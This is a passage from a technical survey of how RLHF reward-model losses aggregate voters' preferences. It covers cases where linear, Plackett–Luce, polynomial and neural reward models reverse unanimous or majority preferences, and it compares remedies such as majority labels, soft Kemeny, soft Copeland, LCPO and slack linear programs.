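Limiting the size of the weights can push θ out of the cone even when there is only one voter. Hollender and Kraiczy illustrate this with three responses. In a version with specific numbers, the voter's weights are (0.5, 1) and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1), so the voter ranks them a, c, b. If θ must have length 1, the logistic loss is smallest at about (0.998, 0.055), which puts b above c. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in the first feature, so nearly all of θ's length goes to that feature. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement between voters also limits the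 weights, even without an explicit constraint, because large gaps on contested pairs increase the loss.

### Plackett–Luce losses with features

Ge and colleagues' theorem does not cover Plackett–Luce losses on three or more responses, because these losses are not sums of functions of single gaps. Applying the cone argument to the Plackett–Luce formula extends the failure to this case.

*A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) describes a Plackett–Luce model in which a response's utility is linear in its features. The model also includes features of the voter, so different people can weight the same response features differently. Suppose instead that everyone shares one set of weights, and that the four voters of the example rank only a, b and c. The features allow any rewards for these three responses, so training reaches the same optimum as with free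 rewards, with rewards of 1.89 for a, 1.29 for b and 0 for c. The weights are then 0.60 and 0.69, which form a vector at 49°, again outside the cone. If the model later scores c′, c′ gets a reward of −0.03, below that of c, although all four voters would prefer c′ to c.

The reversal can also occur between two responses that everyone has ranked. Let all four voters rank a, b, c and a near-copy c′ at (−ε, ε/4), and let the three majority voters have weights of (1, 5), so that they still prefer c′ to c. As ε shrinks, the Plackett–Luce weights approach 0.35 and 0.87. Since −0.35 + 0.87/4 is negative, c′ has a lower reward than c when ε is small enough.

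This derivation uses only two facts about the loss: for some majority, the optimal weights put a above b, and those weights change continuously as c′ moves away from c. Any training method with both properties can reverse a unanimous preference in the same way.

### Polynomials and small networks

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the voters linear but allow a more flexible reward function, which can be any polynomial of the features up to a fixed degree D. They show in Theorem 1 that unanimity and the majority axiom can both still fail, with only two features and three voters. The theorem applies to losses that are strictly convex, differentiable and bounded below, with ℓ′(0) > 0. This covers the logistic, probit, exponential and squared losses, but not the hinge and truncated squared losses, because they are flat over part of their range.

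Two of the three voters care only about the first feature, and one cares only about the second. All but two of the D(D + 1) + 2 responses lie on lines of slope −2, placed so that a response with more of the first feature than another always has a lower sum of features. The reward −x₁ − x₂ therefore ranks these responses as the majority does, although it puts a negative weight on both features and no voter dislikes either. The positions also make this reward fit the free-reward optimum exactly, and there are enough responses that no other polynomial of degree D or less fits it as well, apart from an added constant. The remaining two responses are at the origin and at a point slightly higher on both features, which all three voters prefer but training ranks lower.

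A higher degree thus only increases the number of responses that the construction needs, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

Theorem 3 of the same paper gives a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. For every width of at least 2, there is a finite bound on the network's parameters under which training can reverse a unanimous preference. The conditions on the loss are the same as for polynomials. A ReLU network of fixed width is linear within each of a limited number of regions. The construction places so many responses that three of them must share a region in each part of the plane that matters, and three points determine a linear function. Every optimal network then has the same slope, with the wrong sign, near the critical pair. The construction uses 27 responses for a width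 of 2 and 1,683 for a width of 10.

### Uniform comparisons restore unanimity

Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether better data could prevent reversals when rewards are linear in the features. A linear voter's preference between two responses depends only on their difference, y − z. The direction of this difference determines which voters prefer y, and its length determines how much changing the weights changes the gap between the fitted rewards. In their idealized dataset, every direction appears equally often, all differences have length 1, and every voter judges every comparison.

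In this setting, their Theorem 4 guarantees unanimity, including for pairs of responses that are not in the data. The theorem requires at least two voters with different directions and a loss that is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with ℓ′(0) > 0.

Because the data are symmetric, each voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and that voter's vector. A wider angle raises the loss because θ disagrees with the voter on more comparisons. If θ reverses a unanimous preference, we can rotate it closer to every voter's vector without changing its length. This lowers every voter's loss, so θ is not optimal.

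The logistic, probit and exponential losses meet the theorem's conditions. The hinge loss has a corner and the squared loss is not monotone, so the theorem as stated does not cover them. The turning argument still works for both, since it needs only that a gap in the wrong direction gives a larger loss than an equal gap in the right one. For the squared loss, θ points along the average of the voters' vectors after each has been scaled to length 1, and that average is always inside the cone.

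The majority axiom still fails in this setting for every strictly convex loss that meets the other conditions (Theorem 5). Suppose three voters in four share one direction and the fourth has a direction at right angles to it. The squared loss gives a θ 18° from the majority's vector, so it contradicts the majority on comparisons within an 18° range. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable here, because it would make the weights jump from one group's direction to the other's as the first group's share passed one half. In many applications a compromise may be better.

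The lengths of the feature differences matter as well as their directions. Proposition 1, whose proof Hollender and Kraiczy completed with GPT-6, gives a case where directions are uniform but differences along one feature are slightly longer than along the other. Longer differences produce the same gap with a smaller weight, so the logistic loss puts less weight on that feature, which can be enough to move θ out of the cone. Lengths can vary without causing this if they have the same distribution in every direction.

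A developer can equalize the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss, which does not change any linear voter's preferences. In the six-response example, this alone makes the logistic and squared losses rank c′ above c. Equalizing the lengths offers no general guarantee, because the directions in the example are far from uniform. To even out the directions, a developer would have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many would be needed.

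### Large reward models

The linear theorem assumes fixed features. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that developers often also train the embedding, the part of the network that computes the features. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to networks of any fixed depth and width on top of frozen embeddings, and to transformers of a fixed architecture.

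Even if the conjecture is true, its practical meaning depends on whether the model or the responses are chosen first. In the theorems, the size of the model is fixed first, and the responses are then chosen to make it fail. Developers usually start with a given dataset and train a very large network on it. If the network can produce any set of rewards on its training responses, its rewards there are effectively free. On balanced data, the swap argument then shows that unanimous preferences among those responses are preserved, provided that training reaches the minimum. The argument doesn't cover new responses, whose rewards depend on how the network generalizes. For large models, reversals are therefore more likely outside the training data, as with c′ in the Plackett–Luce example.

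*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* measured how often reversals occur with real votes and a frozen embedding. The data come from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups discussing a political question. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements. Each run sampled 500 elections and trained a linear reward on 768 features of each of their 2,000 statements. With the logistic loss, the reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences.

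With free rewards, minimizing the loss would have reversed none of the unanimous preferences, because everyone in an election ranked the same four statements. The 2.24% therefore comes from the shared weights, or from training that stopped before reaching the minimum. Training with a different objective on the same kind of sample produced weights that reversed only 0.44% of the unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the other majority preferences, so the features are not the main obstacle. The majority figure is harder to interpret, because minimizing the logistic loss reverses some majority preferences even with free rewards.

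How much a small rate of unanimous reversals matters depends on who the voters are. Large groups of human raters rarely all agree on a pair. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with models whose voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One response will often be better than another on all three, and a reversal in such a case means that training favors the response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

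## Changing the labels or the loss to respect majorities

Majority reversals occur even with free rewards, because the losses add up votes from different pairs and a lopsided vote on one pair can outweigh a narrow majority on another. To prevent this, a developer can replace the votes on each pair with the majority's answer, use a loss that counts contradicted votes, or impose the majority preferences as constraints.

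### Training on the majority's answer

Ge and colleagues study a loss that includes φ(r_a − r_b) once if more than half of the voters prefer a to b and ignores the minority's votes. In the five-voter profile, the training data are A over B, A over C and B over C, which all agree with the majority order.

Their Theorem 3.6 shows that this also works for linear-feature rewards. If φ never increases and has not yet reached its lowest value at a gap of zero, training gives the majority order whenever some weights can produce it. Multiplying those weights by a large number makes every gap large and positive, so the loss on every pair approaches its lowest possible value. Any other ranking has at least one pair with a gap of zero or less, and the loss on that pair keeps the total above the minimum.

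In the earlier six-response example with four voters, ordinary training ranks c above its near-copy c′, although everyone prefers c′. Weights of (1, 3) produce the majority order, so by the theorem the logistic loss on majority labels must rank c′ above c. But c′ overtakes c only once the weights reach a length of about 18, compared with 0.71 in ordinary training. A penalty or an early stop that keeps the weights shorter than that preserves the reversal.

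The theorem does not cover the squared loss, because that loss rises again once a gap exceeds 1, so scaling up the weights eventually increases it. On majority labels in the same example, its best weights are (0.66, 0.02), which still put c above c′. The truncated squared loss meets the theorem's conditions and reaches zero at weights of (10, 40), where every gap in the majority order is at least 1.

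Majority labels also bring back the problem that IPO was meant to solve. A 51–49 split becomes a single label with none opposing it, so when only two responses are possible, DPO drives the losing response's probability towards zero. The truncated squared loss avoids this because it stops widening a gap once the gap reaches 1. But no choice of φ can recover the size of the majority, because the labels no longer contain it.

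Copeland's voting rule ranks responses by Copeland score, the number of other responses each one beats by majority. If no pair is tied, majority labels make every recorded share 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score in the new data is its Copeland score divided by the number of rivals. With free rewards, the squared loss and the logistic loss with a small penalty on squared rewards both rank by Borda score, so with majority labels they rank by Copeland score.

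Unanimity also holds when rewards are unconstrained. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats every response that b beats, and any response that beats a also beats b. So a dominates b in the majority labels, and the swap argument applies.

### One annotator per comparison

Many preference datasets have only one label for each pair, so the recorded shares are all 0 or 1, as they are with majority labels. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency when each pair has one label. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* reports that Xiao and colleagues also weight the Bradley–Terry loss by majority indicators, which implements Copeland's rule for unrestricted rewards.

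With one annotator, however, the recorded majority is one person's answer. Suppose a different random voter from the five-voter profile labels each pair. The labels match the population's majority order (A, B, C) only 36% of the time, put B first 40% of the time, and form a cycle the remaining 24%. A model can fit these labels perfectly and still contradict most of the population.

A large reward model may not fit each label separately. If it treats similar prompts alike, it will tend to average their labels, which brings back the 60–40 shares and the Borda order. Recovering the population's majority on a given pair takes several annotators. When the population is split 60–40, the majority of five random annotators matches the population's majority 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 matches it 85% of the time.

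### Why majorities alone cannot guarantee unanimity

If the reward is linear in the features, training on majority labels can still reverse a unanimous preference when no weights produce the majority order. Ge and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.7 that this can happen under every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority, whatever its loss.

Their example is a larger version of the earlier one in which no weights can rank the majority's favorite first. It has nine responses, each with four features. Eight lie one unit from the origin along the axes, in both directions, and the ninth, c*, is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). As before, any weights that are not all zero rank some other response above c*.

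Ge and colleagues then construct several five-voter elections with identical majorities. In each election, c* beats every other response head to head and every voter ranks it second. The elections differ in which responses voters rank first. For each of the eight rivals, there is an election in which no voter ranks that rival first, so all five voters prefer c* to it. A rule that uses only majorities must choose the same weights in every election. Whichever rival those weights rank above c*, the rule reverses a unanimous preference in one of the elections.

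More features could let the rewards match the majority order, but they cannot remove a cycle in the majority preferences. Dong and colleagues split the logistic loss in excess of a perfect fit to the pairwise shares into a part caused by features that fail to distinguish responses and a part caused by shares that no single reward can match. They show that as features become more detailed, a lower bound on the first part falls while one on the second can rise. In their experiments, which included data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The increase beyond that number must come from limited data, training or restrictions on the rewards, because richer features can still produce every reward that coarser ones could, so the exact minimum cannot rise.

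*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) describes a case where one response beats all the others and the cycle is only among the rest. Copeland's rule still puts that response first in this case.

### Counting contradicted votes

The most direct way to follow majorities is to give every contradicted vote a loss of 1, however large the gap, and every other vote a loss of 0. Kemeny's rule chooses the order that minimizes the total loss. In the five-voter profile, the order A, B, C contradicts 4 of the 15 votes, while the Borda order B, A, C contradicts 5. On any pair, following the majority contradicts fewer votes than opposing it, so Kemeny's rule gives the majority order whenever one exists.

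This loss is flat except for a jump at zero, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. An and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth step, which they call soft Kemeny:

φ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(t/τ)).

A smaller temperature τ makes the step steeper. The loss is not convex, so the results that show convex losses reversing majorities do not apply to it.

An and colleagues prove that as τ approaches zero, the soft loss approaches the number of contradicted votes (Theorem 3). Its minimizers approach a ranking with the fewest contradictions among those the model can produce (Theorem 4). Theorem 4 assumes that a minimizer exists at each temperature. With free rewards there usually isn't one, because widening the reward gaps keeps lowering the loss.

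The Plackett–Luce model gives a simpler argument for free rewards on balanced data. With weights e^(r/τ), the probability that b comes above a is φ(r_a − r_b), so the total soft loss is the average number of votes that a random ranking from the model would contradict. This average cannot be lower than the fewest votes that any single ranking contradicts. The rewards can approach that minimum by spreading out in Kemeny's order, and if the best ranking is unique, rewards in any other order cannot get arbitrarily close to the minimum. So the temperature does not affect the optimal ranking when rewards are free, but it matters when a penalty or a fixed number of training steps limits the gaps between rewards.

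Soft Kemeny decreases everywhere, so by the swap argument it cannot reverse a unanimous preference with free rewards and balanced data, but it can when rewards depend on features. An and colleagues list the linear version of Kemeny's rule as satisfying unanimity, but Ge and colleagues give a counterexample in their Theorem C.4. Six voters rank 20 responses, which have seven features and are divided into seven groups. The order within each group depends on which of two weights is larger. To satisfy the majority in every group, the first weight would have to exceed the second, the second the third, and so on up to the seventh, which would have to exceed the first. This is impossible, so at least one group must be ordered against its majority.

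One of the groups is a pair on which all six voters agree. The other groups each have three responses, and five of the six voters agree on their order. Reversing the pair adds 6 contradicted votes, while reversing a group of three adds 12, from 3 to 15. Kemeny's rule therefore reverses the unanimous pair.

### When training gets stuck

Finding the order that contradicts the fewest votes is NP-hard in general, as Duchi and colleagues note in Lemma 7. So no known efficient method is guaranteed to minimize the soft loss for every set of votes. A small example shows how gradient descent can fail. One voter ranks a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and two rank c, a, b. The majorities form a cycle in which a beats b by 3 to 2, b beats c by 3 to 2, and c beats a by 4 to 1.

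The order a, b, c contradicts 8 votes, while b, c, a and c, a, b each contradict 6. If training starts from a, b, c with neighboring rewards 2τ apart, the gap between a and c is 4τ. The soft step is nearly flat there, so the strong majority for c over a has little effect. The two narrow majorities involve smaller gaps and have a larger combined effect, so each training step moves the three rewards further apart. Training never leaves this worse order, which reverses the largest majority.

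Large mistakes cause the same problem even without a cycle. When the gap is 10τ in the wrong direction, a vote has about 1/5,500 of the effect it has at a tie. The logistic loss gives such votes the most weight, which makes training easier but also helps them overrule narrow majorities.

### Soft Copeland with more than two responses

An and colleagues also propose a "soft Copeland" loss. For a vote with gap t, it is

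−s(t) + λt²/2, where s(t) = tanh(k(σ(t/τ) − 1/2))

and σ is the logistic function. The first term levels off for large gaps, so a decisive win should count about as much as a narrow one. The second keeps the gaps finite.

By Theorem 1, the best gap on an isolated pair has the sign of the majority, as it does under the logistic, hinge and squared losses. Theorem 2 covers many responses, but it assumes fixed rewards and shows that a smoothed count of how many rivals each response outranks approaches the exact count. It holds whatever the votes are, so it does not connect the fitted ranking to Copeland's rule.

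On balanced data, the total loss for a pair is a constant multiple of

−(2w(a,b) − 1) s(t) + λt²/2.

If λ is large, the gaps are all small, so s is nearly linear over their range. The loss is then nearly a linear function of the gaps plus a quadratic penalty. The remedy of Duchi and colleagues has the same form and gives the Borda order on balanced data (their Theorem 13). Penalizing the squared gaps is equivalent here to penalizing the squared rewards when the rewards sum to zero. With a large enough λ, soft Copeland is therefore a Borda rule and puts B first in the five-voter profile.

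As λ shrinks, the gaps grow and the threshold in the two-ranking profile falls. With k = τ = 1, it takes these values:

| λ | Share that must rank A, B, C before A comes first |
|---|---|
| Very large | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.630 |
| 0.01 | 0.545 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.5 |

In the five-voter profile, B leads A by 0.12 at λ = 0.1, and A leads B by 0.91 at λ = 0.01. But for any fixed λ > 0, a sufficiently narrow majority still loses, so Theorem 1 does not extend from one pair to many.

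The limit at small λ also differs from Copeland's rule, which treats a 4–1 majority and a 3–2 majority alike. The size of each majority still multiplies s, so opposing the 4–1 majority adds three times as much to the loss as opposing the 3–2 majority. Once s levels off, the total for three responses becomes a count of contradicted votes, as in Kemeny's rule. A developer could obtain Copeland's rule by training an ordinary loss on majority labels.

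The quadratic term can also make an extra win lower the winner's reward, as can happen under IPO. When λ = 0.01, this happens once the gap exceeds about 3.2, because s has flattened enough for the penalty to outweigh the first term. An and colleagues incorrectly state in Proposition 3 that the loss on a vote keeps falling until the gap reaches k/(4λτ), which is 25 for this λ. On balanced data the penalties are the same for every pair, so the swap argument still protects unanimous preferences.

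### Experiments with the modified losses

An and colleagues also tested both new losses in their simulations with free rewards for five, seven and nine responses. The simulations covered transitive preferences, near-ties and cycles, as well as the hidden contexts described earlier. They graph the results but don't give numerical rates. Soft Kemeny came closer to Kemeny's ranking than the logistic loss did, and in the hidden-context test it always chose the response that beat every other, when there was one. Soft Copeland usually found the Copeland winner when the majorities were clear.

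The logistic loss also stayed far from Kemeny's ranking when the preferences came from transitive utilities, which is puzzling. If the vote shares depend on utility differences in the usual way, Kemeny's ranking and the Borda order are the same, and the logistic loss should recover both. Some of the difference may therefore come from sampling or optimization.

Duchi and colleagues tested their penalized linear loss on 100,000 film ratings from 943 users. Models trained with it on 120,000 pairs of films had an average test loss of 0.463, against 0.477 for those trained with either the hinge or logistic loss. The penalized linear loss gave the lowest test loss in all but one run. But their method of turning ratings into weighted preferences guarantees low noise, so the experiment shows little about narrow majorities that conflict with strong preferences on other pairs.

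### Ranking under constraints

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can impose the preferences that the rewards must respect. Ge and colleagues do this with a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, or LCPO. It builds a ranking from the top:

1. Require every unanimously preferred response to rank above the one it beats.
2. Consider the remaining responses in order of Copeland score.
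3. Give the next place to the first response for which some weights can produce the partial ranking and satisfy step 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every place is full.

A linear program can check whether suitable weights exist, and the whole procedure needs at most about m² such checks for m responses. In the six-response example, the Copeland scores run from 5 for a to 0 for c. Some weights rank the responses in the order of these scores, so LCPO returns the majority order, with c′ above c.

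Theorem 4.3 shows that LCPO satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also shows that LCPO ranks a response first if more than half of the voters do, and that moving the winner up on a ballot never makes it lose. Theorem 3.7 does not apply to LCPO because the step that enforces unanimity uses information beyond the majorities.

The guarantee assumes that each voter's ranking comes from some weighted sum of the features. Any voter's ranking satisfies all the unanimous preferences, so under this assumption at least one permissible ranking exists. Without it there may be none, and then LCPO cannot fill even the first place. It is also difficult to know which preferences are unanimous, because a few annotators often agree by chance when the population does not. LCPO would enforce that chance agreement as a constraint.

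Ge and colleagues also give an example in which LCPO ranks candidate a first for each of two groups of voters, but ranks candidate b first when the groups' votes are combined. Linear Kemeny never does this, though it can once it is required to respect unanimity.

LCPO is also limited for RLHF because it determines an order but not the sizes of the reward gaps. Many weights produce the same order but can lead to very different policies, because a response's probability depends on e^(r/β). The developer would need another way to choose among those weights.

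*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulated LCPO on a version of the six-response example, with noisy answers and 60% of voters in the majority. Runs used between 5 and 2,000 comparisons per pair, with 30 random seeds for each size. At 2,000 comparisons per pair, Bradley–Terry training violated both unanimity and the majority order in every run. LCPO never violated unanimity, which it enforces directly, and it followed the majority order in every run with at least 100 comparisons per pair.

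More data thus made the logistic loss fail more often, as the theory predicts for an example designed to make it fail. The 100% rate therefore doesn't estimate how often it would fail on ordinary datasets. Both methods ranked the same response first, so the worse-off group got a utility of −2 from the top choice under either method.

### Linear programs with slack

Sometimes no weights can satisfy the constraints. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* deals with this by adding an individual correction, or slack, to each response's reward:

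r_c = θ · x_c + ε_c.

The minimum-slack program chooses weights and corrections ε_c to minimize the total |ε_c| while giving every required preference a gap of at least η. It also keeps each weight between −1 and 1, because larger weights could reduce the slack without fitting the preferences any better.

The required preferences are the majority preferences, including the unanimous ones. If the majorities form a cycle, the method orders the responses by their number of majority defeats and drops each majority preference that contradicts this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because the preferred response always has fewer defeats. If one response beats all the others, the method also keeps all of its wins. The corrected rewards therefore satisfy unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, with no assumption about the voters (Theorem 1).

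The corrections can produce any ranking of the training responses, even with all the weights at zero. The total slack per election is never more than η⌊m²/4⌋, so if η is small, a small total means little by itself, and it is more useful to measure how much the features reduce it. In the experiment with 500 Habermas Machine elections, η was 0.00001. Four responses in a chain need 4η, so corrections alone would need at most 0.02 across all the elections. With 768 features, the program needed 0.0021, about a tenth of that.

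Only the weights are useful after training, because a new response has no correction, and minimizing the slack does not always give the best weights. In one example, a single voter ranks four responses in the order c₃, c₂, c₄, c₁, and their only feature has the values −1, −2, 60 and −3 in that order. The minimum-slack program gives a negative weight, which gets four of the six pairs wrong. A positive weight would get only two wrong, but it would need more slack to correct the response at 60.

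A second program adds a penalty for each required preference that the weights alone do not satisfy by the margin η. The penalty, max(0, η − θ · (x_a − x_b)), is a hinge loss on majority labels. If the penalty is large enough, the slack hardly affects the choice of weights, and the method is nearly the same as training on the majority's answers.

The method therefore has the same weakness. If it breaks cycles using only the number of majority defeats, its constraints depend only on the direction of each majority. Theorem 3.7 then applies to the weights, so for some set of votes they will reverse a unanimous preference. The axioms hold for the corrected rewards, but not for the linear reward that the developer would use on new responses.

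### Violation rates on real votes

The penalized program produced the low reversal rates quoted earlier for the Habermas Machine data. The minimum-slack program did nearly as well, reversing 0.65% of unanimous preferences and 1.91% of other majority preferences. The minimum-slack program took about 5 minutes and the penalized program 12, compared with 50 for training with the logistic loss.

With fewer features, the comparison is less one-sided. The next table gives the percentage of preferences that each method's weights reversed.

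| Features | Statements | Unanimous, penalized program | Unanimous, logistic | Other majorities, penalized program | Other majorities, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 13.69 | 14.93 | 32.52 | 36.53 |
| 100 | 400 | 5.91 | 5.70 | 17.26 | 29.03 |
| 250 | 2,000 | 8.04 | 6.29 | 24.73 | 29.69 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 5.07 | 3.34 | 16.12 | 26.35 |
| 768 | 2,000 | 0.44 | 2.24 | 1.72 | 22.71 |

In all eight settings with reduced features, the penalized program reversed fewer non-unanimous majority preferences than the logistic loss did. But the logistic loss reversed fewer unanimous preferences in five of the eight. A likely reason is that the program penalizes contradicting a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote equally. Under the logistic loss, a 5–0 vote between responses with equal rewards has five times the effect of a 3–2 vote. A larger penalty for unanimous pairs might reduce those reversals but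 increase reversals of narrow majorities.

In simulated votes with 11 voters, 50 responses and 25 features, the penalized program had the lowest rates of both kinds of violation. Its advantage over the logistic loss grew as the voters disagreed more.

The training settings may exaggerate the advantage. The experiments limited the logistic loss to weights between −1 and 1. This limit hardly matters when the required margin is 0.00001, but it can prevent the logistic loss from reaching the wide gaps needed to fit strong agreement. The logistic solver also stopped after at most 100 iterations.

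The rates are also computed on the same votes that the methods trained on. Five hundred elections with four statements each have 1,500 independent reward gaps, so 768 weights can fit many of them without learning anything that applies to other statements. A test on new elections would show how much of the improvement generalizes.

These experiments all fitted free rewards or linear weights and inspected the resulting ranking, without training a language model. RLHF also optimizes a policy against the rewards, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order. A more informative experiment would have several annotators label each comparison, train one model on their individual votes and another on the majority's answers, and then ask new people to compare the two models' responses to new prompts.
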